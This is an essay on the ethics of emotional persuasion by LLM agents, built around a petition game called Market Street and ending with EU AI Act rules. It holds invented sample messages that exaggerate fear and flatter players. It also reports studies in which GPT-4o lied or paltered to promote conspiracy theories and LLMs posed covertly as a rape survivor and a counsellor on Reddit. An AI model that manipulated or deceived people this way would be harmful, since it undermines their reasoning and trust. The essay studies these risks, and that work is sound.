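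People also need a chance to question what they feel. The philosopher James Hutton accepts that emotions are often a poor guide to ethics, but argues that people can still gain ethical knowledge from them. He reasons that if people drop an emotion-based belief when they find good reasons to doubt it ("defeaters"), their way of forming beliefs from emotions can be more reliable than the emotions themselves. An agent that insists on an immediate signature interferes with this questioning, even if the fear it arouses is justified.

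### Four cases

Suppose that in a city of 300,000 people, police held four innocent people overnight last year because cameras had misidentified them. Here are four messages an agent might write to a player (the facts and messages are invented).

| Case | Message |
|---|---|
| A true and proportionate warning | Police held four innocent people overnight last year after a camera picked them out by mistake. That's rare in a city this size, but it could happen to you, and you couldn't do much to prevent it. |
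| An exaggerated warning | Four innocent people, locked up all night. Four! They were walking home, just like you. Who will the cameras pick tonight? |
| Deserved praise given for effect | You're right that cameras also clear innocent suspects, and hardly anyone thinks of that. It's been a pleasure talking to you. Will you sign? |
| Praise from a system that may admire nothing | I really admire how you stood up to me just now. |

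The first warning may frighten the player a little, but the fear would fit the facts, since four people in 300,000 is a yearly risk of 1 in 75,000. The warning could still mislead by leaving out the crimes the cameras helped to solve. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation. People expect campaigners to be one-sided, and in an election they can hear from the other side, but the exercise doesn't include an opponent for each agent.

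The exaggerated warning contains no false figures, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct. But it suggests that the player is in danger tonight, and the risk is too small to justify that. It repeats a minor danger and treats isolated incidents as a trend, which El-Sayed and colleagues describe as techniques of fearmongering. This is manipulation by their definition, and by Noggle's if whoever is responsible for the message knows how small the risk is. It is still unacceptable if the player notices the technique.

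Deserved praise is harder to judge. If the player has made a good point, pride is warranted, and the praise tells them which part of their argument works. But arguing well is no reason to sign a petition. If the agent adds the praise to make refusing feel rude, a justified feeling influences an unrelated decision, as in the example of the holidays. *Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) lists flattery and charm offensives among ordinary forms of manipulation. One way to check an agent's purpose is to see whether it gives the same praise for an equally good argument when it isn't seeking a signature.

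Even if praising for effect is manipulation, it may be a minor kind. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people routinely use it to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments. On his view, calling a compliment manipulative doesn't settle whether an agent should avoid it.

In the fourth message, the agent makes a claim about itself. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions, so a display of warmth always risks deceiving the user. Whether or not they are right, the designer has no good evidence that the agent admires anyone. "Your second objection is a strong one" avoids this problem because it only assesses the argument. An agent can be right about an argument without admiring the person who made it, just as a chess program can correctly rate a move as strong without admiring the player.

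*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes a stricter standard proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding. To meet it, the speaker must feel the emotion they appeal to, and for the same reason they give the listener. A politician who fears losing votes to immigrants fails if he tells voters to fear crime. An agent that feels nothing would always fail, even when it gives a fair warning about a real danger. But Dowding offers his conditions as enough to guarantee that an appeal isn't manipulative, so an appeal that fails them may still be innocent.

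### The dispute over rhetoric in deliberation

Some political theorists distrust emotional rhetoric even when it isn't manipulative. In theories of deliberative democracy, political decisions get their legitimacy from citizens giving each other reasons. Jürgen Habermas wrote that in ideal deliberation there should be "no force except that of the better argument". Critics of rhetoric worry that a speaker who can move an audience doesn't need good reasons. They also worry that opponents will have to use the same methods to keep up, and that citizens may then choose between speakers by how well they perform.

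In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young argued that calm, orderly argument is itself a style, and that it favours educated people who are used to being heard. If people at a meeting dismiss a tenant because she is shouting about the damp in her flat, they miss what she knows about it. Young therefore defended rhetoric and storytelling as ways for excluded people to get a hearing.

In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), Bryan Garsten traced the distrust of rhetoric to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant. He argued that persuasion can respect listeners, because a speaker has to start from what they already believe and feel, then leave the judgement to them. Flattery on Market Street risks both manipulation and pandering (telling people what they want to hear), which Garsten recognised as dangers of persuasion.

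Other defenders of rhetoric tried to distinguish good rhetoric from bad. Sharon Krause argued in *Civil Passions* (2008) that people can't make moral judgements without feeling, but that fair judgement requires them to consider the feelings of everyone affected. An agent following her advice would ask the player to imagine both being wrongly arrested and being the victim of a crime that a camera could have solved. An agent that only frightens players about their own safety would not meet this standard.

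In *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* (2009), Simone Chambers distinguished rhetoric that makes people think from rhetoric meant mainly to win their support. She was especially concerned about speeches to mass audiences who can't answer back. John Dryzek, in *Rhetoric in Democracy* (2010), distinguished "bridging" rhetoric, which reaches people who see things differently, from "bonding" rhetoric, which strengthens ties within a group. He judged rhetoric by its effect on the whole system of public debate, so a speech that looks bad in isolation may do some good.

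These defences apply unevenly to LLM agents. Young's depends on who is speaking. People at the meeting learn something about the tenant's life from her anger, but an agent imitating that anger doesn't live in a damp flat. Such imitations could also fill the debate and make her harder to hear. Krause and Chambers focus on what rhetoric does for listeners, and an agent could in principle help a player imagine someone else's situation. The player can also answer back in a chat.

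Answering back only helps so much if the agent can't abandon its goal. Dowding also requires the speaker to want to find the truth or reach a real agreement, and to be willing to change their mind. An agent instructed to collect signatures for one policy doesn't meet this condition, however calm it is. Banning emotional language wouldn't fix that, or the false claims that fact-heavy agents made in the British survey experiments. The critics are right to worry about persuasion that doesn't depend on good reasons, but emotional tone is an unreliable sign of it.

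### What changes when the speaker is an agent

A human campaigner can exaggerate, but an agent can do it far more often. Suppose an exaggerated warning sways one listener in 1,000. A canvasser who has 40 conversations a day would sway one person every 25 days, while an agent that has a million conversations a day would sway 1,000 people daily. Matching the agent would take 25,000 canvassers, who would exaggerate in different ways, whereas every copy of the agent has the same instructions. Nobody could read all of its conversations, which is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues recommend a precautionary approach. But scale doesn't guarantee influence, as the eight-week field experiment on basic income showed.

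An agent can also adapt to each person. Susser and colleagues point out that digital platforms collect information about their users' individual weaknesses and keep adjusting during use. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A chatbot may not need such records, because users often reveal their worries in the conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that personalisation lets a manipulator aim frightening messages at anxious people, but they don't regard it as harmful in itself, since a good argument should address the listener's concerns.

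Most people can nag for only so long, because it takes time and may lose them a friend. An agent can persist with almost no effort. It can ask for a signature a fiftieth time as politely as the first, and a worn-down player may sign just to end the conversation. On the other hand, closing a chat window is easier than walking away from a friend. A stranger's agent can't use a friendship to put pressure on the user, though a companion chatbot the user has grown attached to might come close.

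An agent has no personal stake, so the emotion it expresses is weaker evidence than a person's. A neighbour who is frightened of the cameras may have seen something, and she will have to live with the policy and with her reputation if she is wrong. Her fear is some evidence of danger. An agent can't be jailed, so its alarm mostly reflects its instructions and training. Listeners who respond to it as they would to a neighbour's fear are making a mistake, even if the danger is real.

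It is also unclear who is manipulating. If manipulation requires intention, the designer who tells an agent to exaggerate is responsible. But an agent told only to win signatures may start exaggerating on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers, including that manipulation needs no intention and that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people real reasons.

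Klenk's definition fits the reward model in the British experiments well, since that system picked replies for their predicted effect, whether or not they gave good reasons. Oddly, though, if the system chose an accurate, relevant fact, the message might still count as manipulation, while an identical message from a careful campaigner wouldn't. The definition may be better for judging the designer's responsibility than for judging individual messages.

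### Process harm, outcome harm and failed appeals

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when the way an agent influences someone damages their ability to reason and decide for themselves. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. On this account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can have a bad outcome. An agent might use excellent evidence to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal that contains something their child is allergic to. Manipulation can have a good outcome, as when a false alarm frightens someone into seeing a doctor who finds a real illness.

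Akbulut and colleagues used cue counts as a proxy for process harm and changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The two didn't consistently go together, so a developer can't treat a low rate of persuasion as proof that an agent isn't manipulative.

They also hold that manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's reasoning. This is hard to accept when the attempt fails completely. If a player reads "Who will the cameras pick tonight?", laughs, and carries on thinking as clearly as before, the agent has not damaged their reasoning.

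The agent may still have wronged the player. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, so it doesn't have to succeed, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", using whichever reasons, good or bad, will move the person. Someone who does this treats the other person as a machine, even if the attempt fails. If an LLM can't disrespect anyone, this complaint applies to the people who designed or deployed it.

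Whether that is enough to make a failed appeal wrong depends on why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. The first, which comes from Kant, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, which can be true even when the attempt fails. The second is that manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives. That hasn't happened if the player doesn't sign.

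Some philosophers doubt that manipulation takes away autonomy, even when it succeeds. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim. Counting manipulative cues doesn't test it, but researchers could check whether people who have heard an exaggerated warning become worse at recognising a good counterargument, or whether they would still endorse their decision after learning how the agent had influenced them.

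An appeal can also harm people without persuading them. A player might refuse to sign but spend the next week afraid of the police. An experiment that measures only opinions, signatures and donations would record no effect. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people deliberated with agents. As a precaution against this kind of harm, the agents were instructed not to tell participants aggressively that they would deeply regret their choices. Anticipated regret was also one of the strategies in the British petition experiments, so whether an appeal to regret is harmful can depend on how hard the agent pushes.

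Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. A common view is that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but something more important can outweigh it. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a bomb may be doing the right thing, though it would be better to find the bomb without manipulation. Someone collecting petition signatures rarely has such a strong justification.

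The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that some manipulation isn't wrong at all, such as playing on an audience's emotions in a drama or tricking an opponent in a game. People who start a game of persuasion expect the characters to try to fool them. Market Street is such a game, but if a player leaves it with an exaggerated fear of cameras, that fear may affect how they vote in real life.

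## Designing persuasive agents for deliberation and for entertainment

In the Market Street exercise, the trainee can recommend that the designer add, remove or limit any feature. Prégent and Grinbaum set five questions about disclosure, dishonest players, memory, benefits and harms, and objections that don't depend on consequences. They give no model answers and advise trainers to accept that participants will disagree.

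The answers depend on what the game is for. A game meant to teach deliberation should give players both sides and accurate facts, and leave them with opinions they can still defend a week later. In a game meant to entertain, the characters can rant, flatter and lie, because players have chosen to enter a fiction. Market Street has the coins and characters of an entertainment game, but its stated purpose is deliberation, and players might vote on its policies in real life.

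### Disclosing the style settings

The designer has to decide whether players learn each agent's arousal and intensity settings, and when.

| When players learn the settings | What this protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The surprise of the game and the effect a researcher wants to measure | Players can't allow for tactics they don't know about |
| In general terms before the game | Players' choice about whether to take part | Players don't know which agent uses which tactic |
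| At the start of each conversation | Players' chance to allow for each tactic as they meet it | The effect changes, and the notice interrupts the fiction |
| After the last conversation | The measurement, and players' understanding of what happened | Players have already signed |

*The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) discusses the worry that transparency can make a helpful system less effective and so harm the user it was meant to protect. That worry has little force here, because players lose nothing they wanted if flattery stops working once they know about it, even though the campaign loses a signature.

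Researchers have a better reason to delay disclosure, because many real agents won't announce their tactics. They could tell all players in advance that some characters use emotional tactics, then randomly assign half to see the exact settings before each conversation and half to see them afterwards.

A label such as "calm, low intensity" could also mislead players by making an agent sound trustworthy, although tone says nothing about accuracy. A more useful notice would describe the agent's goal as well as its style (this one is invented):

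> This character's goal is to get your signature for AI judges. Its designer told it to sound urgent and use strong words. Nothing you say can change its goal.

Prégent and Grinbaum also ask whether agents should say that they approve or disapprove of a player's replies. Without this feedback, players have to guess what earns coins, but giving it offers a campaigner another chance to flatter them. A separate LLM judge could award the coins after the conversation and give a reason, such as "You noticed that nobody checks the cameras' matches, but you didn't say who should." Players could then dispute a bad award. But the designer would have to run and test a second model, and players would still try to please the judge.

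### Players who misstate their beliefs

An agent that reads a player's messages may detect signs of insincerity even if the designer doesn't want it to, but the designer can decide how the agent responds to them.

Accusing players would be a mistake unless the agent were very accurate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 players, 250 misstate their beliefs, and the agent flags 70 percent of them and 20 percent of the honest players. It would accuse 175 dishonest players and 150 honest ones, so nearly half of its accusations would be false. People who defend an unusual view, or who write awkwardly in a second language, might be especially likely to be falsely accused.

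If the agent ignores players' dishonesty, it avoids false accusations, but many signatures on the petition will mean little. The agent could instead ask, "Is that your own view, or are you testing the argument?" Players can still lie, but they would have less reason to if the answer didn't affect their coins. A switch in the chat window, with the settings "my view" and "trying out an argument", would let players give the same information without interrupting the conversation.

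Removing the incentive to lie is better than looking for liars. Players could earn the same coins for the same quality of argument whether or not they sign. This would also fit one of the measures Prégent and Grinbaum list, that a system shouldn't penalise users for rejecting its suggestions.

An entertainment game can treat bluffing as a skill, and a character who catches a player lying can react dramatically. But the character should stay within the story. It can say "You don't fool me, traveller" as part of the fun, but it shouldn't judge the player by saying "You don't really believe in privacy".

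### What the agents remember

The exercise offers three memory settings: no memory, user ID only, or full conversation history. These presumably concern what an agent keeps after a conversation, since it must remember earlier messages during the conversation to argue.

| Setting | What it allows | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | A fresh start with every agent | Agents repeat themselves and can't build on earlier arguments |
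| User ID only | The game can recognise returning players and limit repeated attempts to earn coins | Someone could link a player's visits and signatures |
| Full history | Agents can follow up on a player's reasoning and notice contradictions | Agents can learn what frightens or flatters a particular player |

Each agent meets the player once, and the game erases all conversation records when the player buys food. Within one session, an agent's stored history is therefore useful mainly if agents share it. Sharing is the other choice that Prégent and Grinbaum present to the designer.

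If the six agents shared what a player told them, they would act as a single campaigner. Suppose a player tells the agent promoting free medical care from AI models that she is afraid of losing her job. The next agent could use that fear to promote AI judges, as in the earlier example of the couple choosing whose family to visit. Sharing would also spoil an experiment, because each conversation would depend on what the player had told the previous agents. For deliberation, the best choice is no memory and no sharing. An entertainment game has more reason to let characters gossip, provided they gossip about events in the story and not the player's life.

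Organisers can keep a record of conversations even if the agents have no memory of them. Prégent and Grinbaum's list of recommendations includes logging conversations where there is a risk of manipulation, but also collecting only necessary data. Erasing everything protects players' political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, but it also destroys the evidence a player would need for a complaint or an auditor would need to find an agent that invents facts. With players' consent, the organisers could keep a sealed copy, inaccessible to the agents, for a fixed period such as 30 days. They would also need a rule for when to erase the records of players who never buy food, since the exercise doesn't include one.

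### One benefit and one harm

Prégent and Grinbaum ask for one measurable benefit and one measurable harm. A good benefit to measure would be players' ability to argue against their own view. Before and after the game, players would write the strongest argument they could for the other side. People who hold that opposing view would rate the texts without knowing when each was written. A control group would read the same arguments as plain text, to show whether playing the game improves this ability more than reading does.

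To increase this benefit, the designer could pay coins for stating an opponent's best point and give each policy one agent in favour and one against. The order of speaking should be random, because *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* found that later speakers had more influence on the group's decision in simulations with LLM agents.

A suitable harm to measure would be signatures that players later want back. After a week, researchers would show players how the agent had been instructed and the best case against the policy, then ask whether they would sign again. Some people would change their minds anyway, so the researchers would compare urgent agents with calm ones. Suppose 1,000 players meet each kind (the figures are invented):

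| | Signed | Would not sign again | Would still sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm agents | 400 | 60 | 340 |
| Urgent agents | 500 | 110 | 390 |

Urgency adds 100 signatures on the day, but the gain falls to 50 a week later. A designer who counted only same-day signatures would overstate how many people the urgent agent had persuaded of a view they could stand by.

The simplest way to reduce this harm is to count a signature only if the player confirms it the next day. The delay removes the pressure of the conversation, although some sincere supporters will forget to confirm. An entertainment game doesn't need this precaution if signatures have no effect outside the game. Its designer might instead measure whether players are still upset the following day.

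### Objections that don't depend on consequences

Even if Market Street made every player a better debater and harmed nobody, one objection would be that the game pays for political support. A signature is supposed to express a judgement, and many people think it is wrong to buy a vote even when the buyer and seller are both happy with the deal. The fact that the coins are imaginary is a good answer if the petition is imaginary too, but not if the names go to a real council.

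A virtue ethicist, who asks what kind of person an activity encourages someone to become, might object that the game gets players into the habit of saying whatever pleases a listener who controls their food. Debating clubs also teach people to argue for things they don't believe, but everyone in the room knows that the organisers assigned the sides. The switch for "trying out an argument" would give Market Street some of that openness.

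Another objection is that citizens owe deliberation to each other, and an agent isn't a citizen with a stake in the outcome. This is a strong reason not to replace public meetings with Market Street, but it matters much less if people only use Market Street to practice, because they can learn without real stakes, as pilots do in flight simulators.

People also seem to value speaking for themselves even when everyone else in the discussion is an AI. In the study of pluralistic agents, which are LLM agents that represent people in a policy discussion, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget. On average, they rated direct discussion with AI agents 7.6 out of 10, being represented by an agent 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI 6.1. The ratings suggest that taking part matters to people apart from having their views represented, though they don't resolve the objection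 about what citizens owe each other.

### Real policies and fictional petitions

If the petition were fictional, officials would no longer receive signatures from people who signed for coins, and nobody outside the game would be misled about public opinion. But the players' own opinions could still change, because the policies are real.

Players should know that the petition is fictional. Hiding this would deceive them, and they would need an explanation afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues gave one to people who had signed petitions for invented groups. Players who know the petition is fictional may sign more casually, which would make a signature even weaker evidence of what they think. This hardly matters for teaching deliberation, because the skill is in how players argue.

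The designer could invent the policy as well, for example by asking whether a colony on Mars should ration music. Players would then have fewer real opinions to change, which makes an invented policy safer for entertainment. But they would also lose the chance to check facts or use their own experience, which is a large part of deliberation, so a real policy with an openly fictional petition is better for training.

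Persuasion in a fictional game may also affect players outside it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In an exploratory analysis, persuading people about one theory also changed their belief in others that the conversation had not covered. A player who learns to fear cameras in a game set on Mars might likewise become warier of cameras at home, although nobody has tested this.

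Games already adapt to players' emotions. Melhart and colleagues describe a loop in which a game arouses a feeling, detects the player's response and adapts. The 2016 horror game *Nevermind* introduces more dangers as the player's stress rises. The player wants to be scared, and the dangers end with the game. The same loop on Market Street would identify which warnings about real policies frighten each player most. Melhart and colleagues also describe games that use the fear of missing out to sell time-limited content, so emotional pressure in a game can cost players real money even when the story is fantasy.

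### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Before people took part in tests of pluralistic agents, the researchers added a guardrail to the agents' system prompts. In it, they told the agents not to "psychologically harm, manipulate, deceive, or threaten" anyone, for example by falsely claiming that a celebrity holds some position, and warned them against aggressive appeals to regret.

The guardrail allowed emotional appeals. The same prompts gave each representative agent a score from 1 to 10 for how analytical it should be, and an agent with a score of 1 was supposed to make simple appeals to emotion and identity. This limit is sensible because it targets pressure and falsehood but leaves room for warranted feeling. However, every human participant had the version with the guardrail, so the study can't show whether it worked. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried that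 people could manipulate the system to gain undue influence.

Another reason not to rely on limiting emotion is that a designer who controls only tone could miss an agent that gains influence by writing long messages. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the agents' scores for being analytical made no detectable difference to their influence over the final budget, but agents that wrote longer messages or cooperated less had more influence. The listeners were LLMs, so people might respond differently.

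Costello and colleagues provide much better evidence for another safeguard, telling the model to use only accurate claims. In one experiment, they allowed GPT-4o to lie and randomly assigned it to argue for or against the participant's chosen conspiracy theory. In a later experiment, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
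|---|---|---|---|
| May lie | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8 percent |
| Accurate claims only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9 percent |

The instruction cut the misleading effect by about three-fifths compared with this version, while the small drop in the debunking effect was not statistically significant. Part of the gain came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory it was assigned, and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 percent of its earlier effect. It used true statements that were misleading in combination, a practice called paltering. For example, an agent could correctly report that a government once ran secret experiments and leave the listener to infer that it is running one now.

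An accuracy rule would probably protect players on Market Street less well than it would protect people discussing conspiracy theories. More than nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so accurate facts tended to count against them. A proposal for AI judges isn't true or false in the same way, and an agent could defend it using only accurate facts while leaving out every serious objection. An accuracy rule therefore needs an opposing agent or a balanced fact sheet alongside it.

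Designers also have to test the rule on the model they plan to use. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with 88 to 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking may have changed.

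Debriefing worked well in the same experiments. After the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. With the ordinary GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The drop below the starting level is welcome for a false theory, but a debriefing about AI judges that left players more opposed to them than before would itself be a form of persuasion. For policy questions, a debriefing should correct false claims, reveal the agent's instructions and give the best arguments on both sides. The corrections in the experiments came immediately, so the results are weak evidence about players who leave early and are debriefed a month later.

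Prégent and Grinbaum's own list contains 119 measures, and some of their other exercises allow trainees to choose no more than eight. These six would make the most difference to Market Street:

| Measure | What the designer could change |
|---|---|
| Tell users when a system is trying to influence them | State each agent's goal and style |
| Encourage reflection instead of immediate reactions | Stop agents from demanding a signature "now" |
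| Avoid extremes such as sycophancy and exaggeration | Remove insincere praise and inflated dangers |
| Add friction to the interaction | Ask players to confirm a signature the next day |
| Don't penalise users who reject suggestions | Pay the same coins whether or not they sign |
| Log interactions that carry a risk of manipulation | Keep a sealed record for a limited time |

The rule against extremes conflicts with the game's basic design, since an urgent agent with high verbal intensity is likely to exaggerate. The designer could keep the urgent tone but check every factual claim and every description of a risk. Prégent and Grinbaum developed the list with academic, policy and industry partners and revised it after training sessions. They do not report an experiment on whether any of the measures reduces manipulation, so designers can take ideas from the list, but using it does not prove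 that a project is safe.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich skipped several of these protections in an experiment that became public in April 2025. They used LLMs to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Readers did not know that they were in an experiment or that an AI had written the comments. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

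Some of the accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments extra authority, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, another LLM inferred details such as age, gender, ethnicity and political views from a user's past posts, so the reply could be tailored to that person.

The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators informed the forum and complained to the university, which issued a warning to the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish the results.

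The researchers defended the experiment by saying that AI persuasion is an important danger, that people would behave differently if they knew about the test, and that a team member had checked each comment for harm. This defense has some merit, because experiments with paid volunteers can't fully show how people respond to an agent they meet by chance, and ethics committees sometimes allow deception when the risk is small and no other method would work.

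But the risk wasn't small, and other methods were available. People came to the forum to discuss sincerely held and sometimes painful views, and a reader who confided in an AI posing as a rape survivor could reasonably feel betrayed. Velez and colleagues later studied hidden persuasion with users whose consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive content. OpenAI had tested its models on posts from the same forum by having paid raters judge the replies. Ratings are a weaker measure of persuasion than a changed opinion, but nobody on the forum became an unwitting participant.

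The false identities also made the results harder to interpret. If a comment by an invented counsellor changed someone's mind, the cause might have been the argument or the reader's trust in a qualification that didn't exist. The team could contact the moderators but had no reliable way to reach everyone who had read the comments without replying.

A researcher could avoid these faults on Market Street by asking players to consent to emotional persuasion in general, without saying which agent uses which style. No agent would claim to have lived a human life or to have a profession. Players would learn the details at the end and could then withdraw their data, so the researcher would need to keep the link between each player and their record until then.

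### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires disclosure for others. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law, lists as in force. The amendment added two prohibitions and removed nothing that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

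| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover Market Street? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, but an ordinary version probably wouldn't break it |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless this is obvious to every player |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then | Possibly, because the agents generate text |
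| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Only if the game reads emotions from biometric data, such as a player's voice or face |
| Main duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Possibly, if the game is meant to influence an election or referendum |

According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban in Article 5 of the Act applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially or have that effect, and significant harm is reasonably likely. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices* that the ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025 and that the European Commission's guidelines on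 it are not binding.

An agent that exaggerates the danger of cameras may well be using a manipulative technique. It would be harder to show that an unwanted signature on a petition, particularly a fictional one, is significant harm. The case for significant harm would be stronger if agents drove vulnerable players into severe distress, or if the game paid real money and targeted people who badly needed it. A designer couldn't rely on good intentions, because an effect can be enough.

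The disclosure duty is easier to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must know they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions isn't. Riskier settings, such as those where users are emotionally distressed, may need reminders. A system covered by the duty must also identify itself when asked what it is. The guidelines add that an AI agent should disclose the person it acts for, but they do not require it to disclose its tone. An agent collecting real signatures for a campaign should therefore name the campaign.

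Games may qualify for an exception. The Commission's examples of obvious AI include characters in a single-player game, if the game makes it clear that no other human can take part and the characters' AI nature is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. Market Street might qualify. But the Commission wants providers to interpret the exception narrowly, and fluent characters who argue about current politics are easier to mistake for people than fantasy creatures are. A short notice at the start would take little away from the game, while a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

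An agent that identifies itself as an AI, as the Act requires, could still break the ban on manipulation.

The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. For example, the Commission says that researchers testing whether people can tell an AI's speech from a human's don't have to reveal which is which. Market Street wouldn't qualify for this exclusion if the public used it to practise deliberation, even if researchers also studied the results. A covert experiment like the one on Reddit might qualify, and preventing it would then be up to ethics committees and data protection law.
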